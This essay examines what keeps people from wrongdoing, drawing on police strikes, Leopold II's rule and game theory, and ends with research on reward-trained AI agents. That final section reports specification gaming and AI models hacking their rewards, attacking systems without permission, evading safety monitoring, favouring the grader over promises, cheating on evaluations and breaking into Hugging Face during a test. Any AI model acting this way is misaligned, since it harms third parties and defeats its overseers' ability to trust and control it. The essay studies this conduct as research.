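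Darkness made people harder to catch on both nights, so it can't explain why the nights differed. In 1965 the lights went out on a cold weekday at about half past five, when many shopkeepers were still in their shops. In 1977 they went out after nine in the evening during a heat wave, when most shops had closed and many people were out on the streets. Unemployment was also high in 1977, and the city had laid off police officers during a financial crisis. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

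In 1979, the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed the routine-activity account of crime, in which a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The guardian is often a neighbor, a passer-by or the owner rather than a police officer. Suppose thieves pass 100 shops in an evening and find 10 unattended. If another 40 shopkeepers go home, the thieves have 50 targets instead of 10, although nobody has become more willing to steal.

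The sum describes how one person decides whether to commit an act that is already available, but the routine-activity account explains how often such acts become available, and to whom. It also shows why q may stay fairly high without police, as long as other people are watching. If frightened people stay indoors, they protect their homes and give robbers fewer victims on the street, but they leave their shops unguarded.

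### Espírito Santo, 2017

In Brazil, the military police of each state patrol the streets and answer emergency calls, while the civil police investigate crimes. In *Greves policiais* ("Police Strikes"), Bachett and Caruso (2025) used news reports and interviews to reconstruct a 22-day strike by the military police of Espírito Santo, a state of about four million people. The law forbade the officers to strike, so their wives and other relatives blocked the barracks gates from 3 February 2017, and the officers claimed they couldn't get out.

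The state usually had about six homicides a day. According to the detectives' union, there were 8 on the Saturday after the blockade began, 17 on Sunday and 43 on Monday, followed by 17, 12 and 16. That makes 113 in six days, about three times the usual number. Estimates for the whole 22-day strike range from 210 to 224 homicides, 59 to 70% more than the usual 132.

Looters raided shops in several towns, and the office that handles vehicle theft recorded 200 cases in 24 hours. These figures are less reliable than the homicide count. The head of the detectives' union said officers had received a veiled order to stop updating the crime data. Victims also have little reason to report a stolen phone when the police won't respond.

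In the wealthier districts, life went on almost as usual until Monday, although the patrols had largely disappeared by Saturday. Bachett and Caruso argue that it took people a few days to realize that nobody would answer a call for help, and that videos of looting and shootings spread the news. People's decisions depend on what they believe the q in the sum to be. Copenhagen's newspapers may have kept that belief high by giving so much space to the few convictions. Trolle admitted that this impression of normal law enforcement was mostly bluff.

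Others soon took over some of the policing. About 200 federal officers arrived on Monday night, and the combined federal force eventually grew to 3,000. Shops and wealthy neighborhoods hired guards, and residents elsewhere organized patrols. In some poor districts, drug traffickers or militias of current and former state agents kept order.

According to the union's figures, reported by Dolzan (2017), 85 of the first 149 victims were men from the poor outskirts of the state capital. Residents of those areas said that a death squad had carried out executions on the Sunday night, and some suspected that striking officers were involved. Even if a different person had committed each of the 224 killings, the killers would be only about one in 18,000 inhabitants, though nobody counted the looters.

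### Larger comparisons

Dramatic strikes attract attention, so these episodes probably exaggerate what usually happens. Pfuhl (1983), in *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime*, compared reported burglary, robbery, larceny (ordinary theft) and car theft in 11 American cities that had police strikes, and found much smaller effects. This may be partly because striking officers don't record crimes. Some strikes are only partial, and Bachett and Caruso note that crime tends to rise less if the police still answer emergency calls.

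Police can also cut back some of their work without any visible rise in crime. The Society Pages, a social science website, describes a winter when New York officers who were angry with the mayor made far fewer arrests for minor "quality-of-life" offenses. Reported crime stayed much the same as the year before. But the officers hadn't left the streets, so a robber still risked meeting one.

Homicide is a better measure when the police are away, because doctors register deaths whether or not an officer writes a report. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) used Brazilian death records to study 29 military police strikes between 2000 and 2019. It compared daily homicides in states with and without a strike, before and after the strike began. Homicides rose by 45% on average, and by about 65% on the second and third days. They hadn't been rising beforehand, and deaths in car accidents didn't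 increase, so the strikes probably caused the rise.

Mancha cites an earlier Brazilian estimate of only a 16% rise, but it used monthly figures, and most of the strikes lasted less than a week. A seven-day strike that raised killings by 69% would add 16% to the total for a 30-day month. At the other extreme, *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) estimated that homicides in the state of Ceará rose by between 110 and 250% during a 2020 strike that cut the police presence roughly in half.

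Mancha looked more closely at Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, where two gangs were fighting over the drug trade. In the districts they disputed, suspected gang members accounted for about 70% of the increase in deaths. He argues that each gang has more to gain from attacking when the police are away, and neither can trust the other to hold back. If so, a strike raises G in the sum as well as lowering q. The victims' records don't prove who killed them, since a death squad might choose the same targets, but the rise still seems to have come mainly from people already involved in violence.

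The civil police went on strike much more often, 194 times in Mancha's data, and the average number of homicides during those strikes was no different from usual. Patrols therefore seem to restrain killers more than detectives do, at least in the short run. Trolle, by contrast, thought the prospect of an investigation mattered most. Both could be right, because a killer in Brazil could expect detectives to investigate after the strike, while a thief in Copenhagen did not know when detectives would return.

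This expectation makes strikes a weak test of what people would do if they were permanently free from punishment. The diplomats in New York had years to learn that nobody would make them pay, but most striking police are back at work within days. Mancha cites a study by Piza and Chillar of a more lasting change. Newark, New Jersey, laid off 13% of its police officers in 2010, and crime rose significantly compared with neighboring Jersey City, which made no such cut.

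### More crimes or more criminals

We can't tell from a rise in crime how many people have begun to offend. Sherman (1992) reports that about 3% of a city's population produces more than half of its crime and arrests. If that 3% commits exactly half of the crimes and then becomes three times as active, crime doubles with no new offenders.

A small share of Copenhagen's residents could have committed all the burglaries there. In the days after the police disappeared, residents reported about 110 burglaries a day, and Trolle thought the true figure was at least double. Some reports were insurance fraud, but even if there really were 220 burglaries a day, the burglars could have been 220 people who broke in somewhere every night, 1,540 who did it once a week, or 6,600 who did it once a month. Copenhagen had about 700,000 inhabitants, so even the last group would be less than 1% of the city.

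Something besides the police therefore seems to keep most people from robbing and killing each other. Otherwise, we would expect far more people to have taken part, especially in Copenhagen, where they had months to notice that thieves were getting away with it. Robberies there peaked in February and then fell, although the police were still gone. By spring, people could see that the war was ending and might have held back because they expected the police to return soon, but for most of the winter they had no such reason.

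We can't conclude that the majority had a strong conscience, because they still had other reasons to behave. Neighbors would remember a thief, householders might be armed, and nobody gained enough lasting power over others to disregard their opinion. Crime figures also miss most small dishonesty, such as the lies people tell in private dice games. The sixfold rise in "lost" ration coupons suggests that fines had been preventing some of this dishonesty.

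The opportunity explanation fits the minority much better. Burglars, robbers and gangs quickly took advantage of the absence of police and disrupted life for everyone else. During the worst week in Espírito Santo, schools and clinics closed, buses stopped running, and most people around the capital stayed indoors.

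## One king, two countries: Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

A thief in a city without police still has neighbors, friends and perhaps an employer who could turn against him, but some rulers depend on almost nobody. Leopold II ruled one country under a constitution and another as he pleased. He was king of Belgium from 1865 until his death in 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a vast territory in central Africa. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007) treats this as a natural experiment, since the same man with the same upbringing ruled both countries at once. He argues that Leopold behaved differently in them because he faced different constraints.

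### What he did in each country

In Belgium, Leopold could appoint and dismiss ministers, and he twice removed governments whose policies he disliked. But he depended on an elected parliament, and he complained openly that the constitution limited his power. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873, during his reign. In 1886 he supported a large program of road and railway building, partly to reduce unemployment. He also supported an 1889 law that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to a twelve-hour day. Bueno de Mesquita also credits him with helping to extend the vote to all adult men.

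Leopold answered to no parliament in the Congo and never went there. His agents first took ivory, then forced people to gather rubber. He set quotas for villages and left an armed force, the Force Publique, to enforce them. Its members had low salaries and earned most of their income from commissions, and no law limited what they could do. They beat, mutilated and killed people who brought too little. They received rewards for killing "rebels" and had to show severed hands as proof, which encouraged them to cut hands off anyone they could catch. An American witness saw children's hands among those of supposed warriors.

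Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed. That number is very uncertain because nobody counted the population before Leopold took over. In the 1920s, colonial officials estimated the population at roughly ten million. If 20 million people had lived there before Leopold, the population fell by ten million, but if there had been 12 million, it fell by two million. A fall in population also reflects deaths from disease and hunger, and children who were never born, so it isn't a count of murders. Forced labor made disease and hunger worse, but nobody can say exactly how many of these deaths it caused. The eyewitness reports of killing and mutilation don't depend on any of these estimates.

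Trade records helped expose Leopold. Edmund Morel, who worked for a British shipping company, noticed that great wealth was arriving from the Congo while almost nothing but weapons went back, and he concluded that the rubber came from slave labor. Foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament forced Leopold to hand the territory to the Belgian state in 1908. Bueno de Mesquita adds that Leopold gave it up only after people learned he was terminally ill, when his associates could no longer count on him to make them rich.

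### Constraints or character

Bueno de Mesquita uses "selectorate theory", which he developed with colleagues, to explain the contrast. The theory assumes that every ruler wants first to stay in power and second to control as much money as possible. The "selectorate" is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the ruler needs.

Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend. He can build roads worth 2 to every inhabitant, or divide the money among his essential supporters. Ten supporters would get 100 each and prefer the cash, but a thousand would get only 1 each and prefer the roads. So a ruler who needs more than 500 supporters does better by building roads, whether or not he cares about the people who use them.

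A small coalition also makes its members loyal. If the ruler picks his ten supporters from 1,000 suitable people, a supporter who helps a rival to power has perhaps a one in a hundred chance of joining the new inner circle. He will stay for much less than 100, so the ruler can keep the rest. In his 2009 book *The Predictioneer's Game*, which presents the argument for general readers, Bueno de Mesquita says that whether leaders do a good or a lousy job depends on how many people they have to keep happy.

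The theory fits the Congo better than Belgium. When Leopold came to the throne, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote. Most of the workers who gained the right to strike in 1873 had no vote, so he didn't need their support in the theory's sense. He may have feared unrest or wanted to help them. Bueno de Mesquita himself quotes a generally hostile biographer who thought Leopold favored relieving misery "in a spirit of benevolent paternalism" throughout his life. Under the theory, rulers also prefer the smallest coalition they can get, so his support for a wider vote is hard to explain unless he had little choice. Political scientists also disagree about how well the theory predicts what leaders do in other countries.

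Leopold may have cared more about Belgians. In the sum G − qS − δL − m, his internal penalty, m, may have been high for wronging Belgians and close to zero for wronging Africans he never saw. If so, he would have behaved much as he did even if he had held equal power in both countries. Racism and distance could each have lowered m.

Some other governments of the Congo help distinguish between these explanations. Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in 1965 and ruled for 32 years, was himself Congolese.

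| Ruler | Racial difference from subjects | Ruled from abroad | Who could hold the ruler back | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold in Belgium | No | No | Parliament and voters | Economic growth and social reforms |
| Leopold in the Congo | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody until about 1908 | Forced labor, mutilation and mass killing |
| Belgian state in the Congo, from 1908 | Yes | Yes | Parliament and voters in Belgium | Poor, but much better than Leopold's |
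| Mobutu in the Congo | No | No | A small circle and the army | Large-scale theft, torture and killing |

The change in 1908 is good evidence that constraints mattered, because the new rulers were just as foreign and distant. However, the rest of the world was also watching more closely by then. Mobutu's rule shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without racism or distance. Both may still have made Leopold's rule worse, since Bueno de Mesquita attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to Mobutu and millions to Leopold. Mobutu also took over a country that colonial rule had shaped, where mines and foreign aid could pay for an army without much taxation.

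Leopold also delegated the violence, so he needed only enough indifference to set up the system and collect the money. The men who cut off hands faced pressures of their own. One soldier told a Danish missionary that his superiors would kill the soldiers if they failed to bring rubber, and that an official had promised them a shorter term of service in return for plenty of hands. Suppose that, for a soldier, the reward for attacking a village is worth 5, avoiding punishment is worth 100, and his conscience counts 60 against the attack. The attack is still worth 5 + 100 − 60 = +45 to him. Outside pressure restrains most people from cruelty, but here it drove men to cruelty they might otherwise have avoided.

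### When cooperation stops paying

L, the lost cooperation in the sum, depends on how much one side needs the other. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets T = 5 that round, but the partner never cooperates again, and from then on each gets only P = 1.

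With a weight of δ on each following round, cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T now plus δP/(1 − δ) later. Cooperation is at least as good if

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so an entirely selfish person will cooperate if the next round matters to them at least half as much as this one.

Now suppose that one side is so strong that it still does fairly well after cooperation has broken down.

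| What the strong side gets from conflict (P) | Lowest δ at which it cooperates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |

Since δ can't be more than 1, no amount of patience will make the last ruler cooperate. He gets 4 from permanent conflict and only 3 from peace, so his victims' retaliation doesn't deter him. Leopold was roughly in this position in the Congo. Villagers could resist, but the Force Publique could still take their rubber. In Belgium, he couldn't have kept the revenue coming in while putting down a hostile parliament and a general strike.

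Conscience can make up for a lack of dependence. If guilt, m, lowers the strong side's payoff by 1.5 in each round of cheating or conflict, the condition becomes δ ≥ (5 − 1.5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 0.5, so a moderate m restores the threshold that applied between equals. If m is 2 or more, the strong side cooperates however little it cares about the future.

Victims can also leave. Suppose a shopkeeper gains 2 by overcharging a customer, and ten other people hear about it and switch to another shop. If each would have brought him 1 in future profit, he loses 10 without anyone punishing him. This "partner choice" makes a good reputation valuable even when nobody is willing to fight. But if his is the only shop for miles, the ten will complain but keep buying from him.

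A similar idea appears in research on animal groups. Summers's *The evolutionary ecology of despotism* reviews models in which a dominant animal must give subordinates enough to stop them from leaving or fighting. The harder it is to leave, the less the dominant must give. In human terms, suppose a laborer produces 10 a week for a landlord and could earn 6 elsewhere. If moving costs the equivalent of 1 a week, the landlord must let him keep at least 5. If guards, debts or a desert raise that cost to 6, the landlord can take everything beyond what keeps the laborer alive and working. People who can fight back effectively also get better terms, even if they never fight.

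### From hunter-gatherers to emperors

Most hunter-gatherer societies are fairly equal, and their members work to keep them that way. Summers describes a survey by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that people in such societies on four continents resist anyone who tries to dominate them. They criticize, mock and disobey him, move away, drive him out and sometimes kill him. Weapons help, because several people with spears or arrows can attack a strong man at little risk to themselves.

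Larger societies with steeper hierarchies began to appear around 10,000 years ago. Farming produced surpluses that rulers could take and store, and people who depended on particular fields couldn't easily leave. Summers thinks these conditions made exploitation more rewarding for people who had long been willing both to cooperate and to exploit each other, so there is no need to assume that humans evolved new despotic tendencies. Bueno de Mesquita makes the same argument about a single ruler, Leopold.

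*Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (Betzig, 1986) tested part of it with accounts of how people resolved conflicts in more than a hundred societies. According to Summers, Betzig found that as hierarchies gained more levels, elites became more able to kill commoners without punishment and to impose taxes and fines. Rulers also used their power to have more children. *Means, variances, and ranges in reproductive success* (Betzig, 2012) compared how much the number of children varies among men in different kinds of society. The range reached 15 or 16 children among hunter-gatherers and 80 or 85 among people who herded animals and grew gardens. In the first civilizations, from Mesopotamia to Peru, emperors fathered hundreds of children. They also kept large numbers of women under guard, so these figures partly reflect captivity.

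Betzig's comparison covers far more people than one king's career. If scruples alone had restrained rulers, we would expect some great empires to have had modest emperors who couldn't kill commoners at will. Her evidence suggests that few did. But a correlation between hierarchy and despotism doesn't show that power changed anyone. Ambitious men may have built the hierarchies, or war could have produced both the hierarchies and the harsh rulers.

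### Giving students power over other people's pay

Researchers have to give people power at random to find out whether power itself corrupts. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), using a version of the dictator game in which some participants decided how much they and their followers earned.

In the first experiment, 162 Swiss business students each made one decision as leader. Each had either one follower or three, and either three options or four. The selfish options paid the leader more but cost the followers more in total than the leader gained. The fourth option was the most profitable for the leader and the most harmful to the followers. With one follower and three options, about 39% of leaders chose selfishly. Having either three followers or a fourth option raised this to about 60%, and having both raised it to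 78%.

In the second experiment, students first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose a selfish option. The researchers told everyone the result and then had 168 of the students make 15 decisions as leaders, in three stages of five. They gave 72 of the leaders more power at the second and third stages.

| Stage | Followers and options of leaders who gained power | Selfish all five times, leaders who gained power | Selfish all five times, other leaders |
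|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One follower, three options | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | Three followers, three options | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | Three followers, four options | 39% | 15% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but the actual choices show the same pattern. Excluding the few leaders who had called a selfish choice responsible, 47% of those without extra power never chose selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with it. Students who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but this didn't protect them from the effect of more power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone, although this result needs repeating in a larger group.

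Bendahan and colleagues suggest that powerful people suffer less when they break a social norm. In their model, a leader gains 1 for every unit taken beyond what the norm allows, but also suffers a psychological penalty that shrinks as power grows. If that penalty is 1.2 per unit for a weak leader and 0.8 for a powerful one, taking 50 units too many leaves the weak leader 10 worse off and the powerful leader 10 better off. Power would therefore corrupt by lowering m.

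The experiments don't establish this, because the extra power also changed the payoffs. With one follower, the ordinary selfish option cut that person's pay from 70 points to 10. With three, it cut each person's pay only from 70 to 50, which may have felt less cruel. The fourth option raised the leader's possible gain over the default from 50 points to 150, so a leader whose conscience hadn't changed might have found selfishness worthwhile for the first time. Selfishness increased most when this option appeared, and the increase from adding followers alone narrowly missed statistical significance in this experiment.

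The experiments also do not test dependence, because no leader, weak or powerful, had anything to fear from a follower. Still, more than half of the students without extra power broke their own standard at least once for money, which suggests that m was small for many of them when the victim was an anonymous classmate.

### Rulers who held back

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides of whether pride in being honest or kind survives without other people to keep it in check. The pessimistic side is that people "go off the rails" when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimistic side is that Lee Kuan Yew had a great deal of power for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble".

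Lee was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Bueno de Mesquita also counts him, along with China's Deng Xiaoping, among the few civic-minded autocrats. But Lee had to win elections, and Byrnes's optimist admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute. His government imprisoned some opponents for years without trial. Lee's record is evidence that a strong ruler can govern well for decades without looting the country, but it isn't evidence that he would have treated a serious rival gently.

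Some rulers have given up power voluntarily. George Washington resigned his command in 1783, when some Americans would have accepted him as king. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, pressed his subjects to accept an elected parliament and abdicated in 2006, though no revolt was forcing him to. But in the early 1990s his government had driven out tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking people. The Roman dictator Sulla also stepped down, after having large numbers of his enemies killed. Selectorate theory assumes that rulers want power above everything else, and a ruler who gives it up is an exception. But giving up power is little evidence of how he treats people he regards as enemies or outsiders.

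Byrnes thinks that some proud and principled motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He gives his own honesty as an example. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feels ashamed. He concludes that he mainly cares about living up to his image of himself as honest and correct, rather than about being exposed, because he barely minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. An absolute ruler might keep that kind of pride, but everyone around him has a reason to praise whatever he does. If pride depends on whose admiration we imagine, years of flattery could make him proud of almost anything.

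History is a poor guide to how often this happens, because people who reach absolute power are not typical. Bendahan and colleagues point out that corrupt people may be more likely to seek it. Suppose that 120 of 10,000 ambitious people are callous, in line with the strictest estimates of psychopathy, and that each has a 1% chance of becoming dictator, compared with 0.05% for each of the others. On average, 1.2 of the callous people and about 4.9 of the others would become dictators. Nearly a fifth of the dictators would then be callous, about 16 times the share in the original group, even if power never changed anybody.

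Selection continues after a ruler takes office. Bueno de Mesquita says that autocrats are most likely to fall in their first year or two, while supporters are still deciding whether the new ruler can reward them. A kind new ruler who spends the army's money on schools may not last long enough to appear in a list of the world's dictators.

Hereditary monarchs partly avoid the first of these problems, because they gain power by birth rather than ambition. Comparing kings who inherited nearly unlimited power with kings who inherited a strong parliament would be a fairer test than comparing dictators with presidents. Leopold, however, inherited only Belgium. He acquired the Congo, where he had absolute power, after several failed attempts to get a colony elsewhere, so he had sought that power out.

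## Artificial agents trained on reward

An agent that learns only from a score has no childhood, friends or inborn sympathy. In the sum G − qS − δL − m, its m is zero unless its designers build one in. If reward learning tends to produce ruthlessness, as Byrnes argues, agents that researchers have already trained should show signs of it.

### Loopholes in the score

The older evidence comes from games and simulated robots. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases in which an agent satisfied the literal terms of its objective but not the intended purpose. The collection is now dated, but its simple examples show clearly how this happens.

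In one of them, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for raising the red block's bottom face off the table, since stacking the block would do that. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. According to a correction in the comments on *Specification gaming*, the arm got a fixed reward once the bottom face was above 3 centimeters, so flipping the block was the easiest way to get the reward.

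Another agent played Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish quickly, and to encourage this they gave it points for hitting green blocks on the course. The agent instead drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Suppose each block is worth 10 points and a boat racing to the finish hits 20 of them, for 200 points. A circling boat that hits one every two seconds also has 200 points after 40 seconds, and it keeps scoring, so it has no reason to finish.

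Both agents had only the score to learn from, and neither knowingly ignored what its designers wanted. A better learning algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

One case looks more like deceit. People judged whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The reward depended on what the judges could see, much as Byrnes's programmer can punish only the lies he discovers. But the hand almost certainly had no concept of a judge, and was repeating movements that had been rewarded.

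We can't infer from these cases how often reward learning goes wrong, because nobody collected examples of agents that did what their designers intended. The cases also involve no victim, so a boat that drives in circles is weak evidence of how an agent would treat someone it could exploit.

### When learning agents cooperate

Researchers study exploitation by putting several learning agents into a simulated social dilemma, where each can gain at the others' expense but all do better if they cooperate. According to *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), Leibo and colleagues showed in 2017 that agents learning independently in such games ended up exploiting each other.

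*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested standard learners in three games. In one, Escape Room, each of five agents either pulls a lever and loses 1 point or waits at a door. If at least three pull at the same time, the door opens and everyone waiting there gets 10 points. The best possible total is 17, when three agents pull and two wait (2 × 10 − 3). Agents trained only on their own reward never learned to pull the lever, because pulling it only ever benefits other agents.

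The result changed when the researchers gave each agent a share in the others' rewards. Suppose two agents are pulling, two are waiting at the door, and the fifth gives the others' average reward a weight of w.

| Fifth agent | Its own reward | Average reward of the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls the lever | −1 | (10 + 10 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4.5 | −1 + 4.5w |
| Does nothing | 0 | (0 + 0 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5 | −0.5w |

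Pulling the lever is better whenever w is above 0.2, so the agent doesn't need to care about others as much as about itself. In the experiment, agents with a term like this reached the full 17 points. But the same agents gave up points for the lever every time.

Concern for others didn't make the agents fair in Clean Up either. In this game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Five agents that each valued the others' average reward gathered 1,530 apples, the most of any group, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate almost nothing. This makes sense, since the average doesn't depend on who gets the apples. The best version of the agents that disliked inequality gathered about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

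A dislike of inequality could also leave the whole group much worse off. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share apple patches that stop regrowing if the agents eat too much. Each agent can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. An agent that hates being behind can use the beam to close the gap while losing little itself. Groups of agents with this motive almost stopped harvesting or shot at each other, and ended with an average total of −1,935. An added social motive can therefore make m negative for some acts, as spite does in people.

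The agents didn't need direct access to each other's rewards to cooperate. In one version, each agent learned to predict its own reward and used what it had learned to judge how well another agent was doing. This resembles Byrnes's proposal that the brain reads other people's feelings with the help of its own, and it produced cooperation in all three games. An agent that judges others this way can misjudge those who value things differently, so Mohamed and colleagues tested the method by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up. The agents didn't divide the apples according to who valued them more, but neither did agents that could see the true rewards.

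Some agents learn to cooperate without any social motive. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents only on their own rewards in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple program with randomly chosen habits. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had, so it had to work that out during the game and adapt. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but when the researchers revealed the partner's identity, or let the learners play only each other, they ended up cheating each other.

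The agents cooperated because of L, what an agent loses when its partner stops cooperating, and not out of kindness. An agent that adapts to its partner can be extorted, because the partner can behave so that giving in is the agent's best response. When two extorters met, each pushed the other toward cooperating. But L didn't protect a partner that couldn't push back. In a separate test, a new agent learned to extort a partner that adapted within each game but never learned from one game to the next. Leopold's two countries also differed roughly in whether their people could push back.

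*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses mathematical analysis and finds that self-interested learners can come to cooperate if they value the future over short-term temptation. This matches the repeated game in the previous section.

### Restraint borrowed from people

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train them further, increasingly with rewards for completing tasks. Byrnes accepts in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that today's models are not ruthless by default, because they pick up the scruples of the people they imitate. On this view, their restraint could weaken as other kinds of training come to matter more.

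Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, in the hope that they will develop new sciences. Humans did something similar between the Stone Age and today, with no outside help. The models would have to keep deciding which new ideas to retain, and he thinks errors would accumulate unless they judged ideas by results. Training on results would then gradually outweigh what the models had learned from people.

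For example, suppose a model starts with 10 trillion words of human text and each year learns from another 10 trillion words that it writes itself. Human text makes up half of its training data after one year and a tenth after nine. The influence of human text might not shrink as fast, since early training can shape how a model interprets everything later. Byrnes himself doubts that current language models could make this kind of progress.

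A more hopeful commenter put the chance that such systems would stay nice above 50%. Developers already use "character training", in which they train a model to behave like a character with good principles. They could continue this as the model learns, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the new material so that its share never falls toward zero. The commenter added that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

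Byrnes replied that character training works because people who write that they will be honest usually are. If everyone who had written this had then lied, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason developers have to expect the method to work. They could instead have a separate, unchanging model judge the learner's behavior, but he expects a strong learner to find ways to fool it.

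This reply is fairly convincing about a model that has learned alone for centuries, but it doesn't show much about how quickly borrowed restraint fades. Another commenter objected that reward training is already a growing part of how developers build language models. If so, we can check how the models' restraint has changed so far.

### Language models that learn to cheat

When a language model exploits a flaw in its reward, researchers usually call it "reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the problem is more serious than in older systems because these models can reason about how they are evaluated. A language model can look for the kind of loophole that the boat in Coast Runners could only find by chance.

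Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tested whether learning to cheat on tasks leads to worse behavior elsewhere. They took a model the size of Opus, a large model from the AI company Anthropic, and gave it extensive reward training in 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew had loopholes. The model learned to exploit the loopholes. In later simulations, it also attacked computer systems without permission, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. In one simulation, it attacked an outside company's system even after describing that system as real.

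Before this training, the model's borrowed restraint had been enough to prevent any unauthorized attacks in these simulations. The before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of the loopholes from that of so much additional training. But the model's written reasoning suggests that the loopholes were the cause, because it expressed a strong desire for a high score when the model did these things.

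The model still behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or offered no way to raise its score by behaving badly. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the task at hand. A model that misbehaves when a score is at stake can therefore be hard to detect, because it can pass ordinary tests of good behavior.

The researchers chose environments with known flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. They think it plausibly shows what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

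### Honesty that depends on the grader

Training on reward can also change whose wishes a model follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined a version of OpenAI's o3 model at several points during its reward training, before any safety training. A version from late in that training was asked for a random odd number, but answered 4 after noticing stray text suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers.

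To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second uses it 20% of the time, the "grader gap" is 60 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences would have a gap near zero.

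The gap tended to grow during o3's reward training. It stayed comparatively small when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer. The model was therefore becoming more sensitive to the grader, not to authority in general.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more than the early version's did. This is close to Byrnes's prediction that an agent punished for lying will learn only not to get caught. A person with an internalized norm would keep the promise whatever they believed the grader rewarded.

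The measurement seems to detect something real. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points on one coding feature, while a copy that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86. The 33-point gap also suggests that a model can favor the grader somewhat without being deliberately trained to cheat. But the o3 versions were unfinished, so the trend doesn't show how the model behaved after OpenAI's safety training.

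### Cheating outside the experiments

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks even though nobody had deliberately trained it to. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbade. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

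| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. They differ so much because the model often cheated on the long tasks that affect the estimate most. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to flaws in the tests. Even so, training on human writing wasn't enough to make the model reliably follow the rules.

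In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then search for the security footage that could expose them.

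Byrnes is right that imitation doesn't guarantee good behavior once a model has learned to pursue a score. But the evidence also supports the more hopeful commenter's view that restraint learned by imitation can survive a great deal of reward training, at least when the model has no score to pursue. Nobody has yet shown whether continued character training could preserve that restraint in every situation.

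### What carries over to a brain-like AGI

None of these systems is a brain-like AGI. The game agents learn from reward, but they have almost no knowledge of people and can do very little. Language models have far more knowledge, but they have imitated people from the start, which a brain-like AGI would not do by default.

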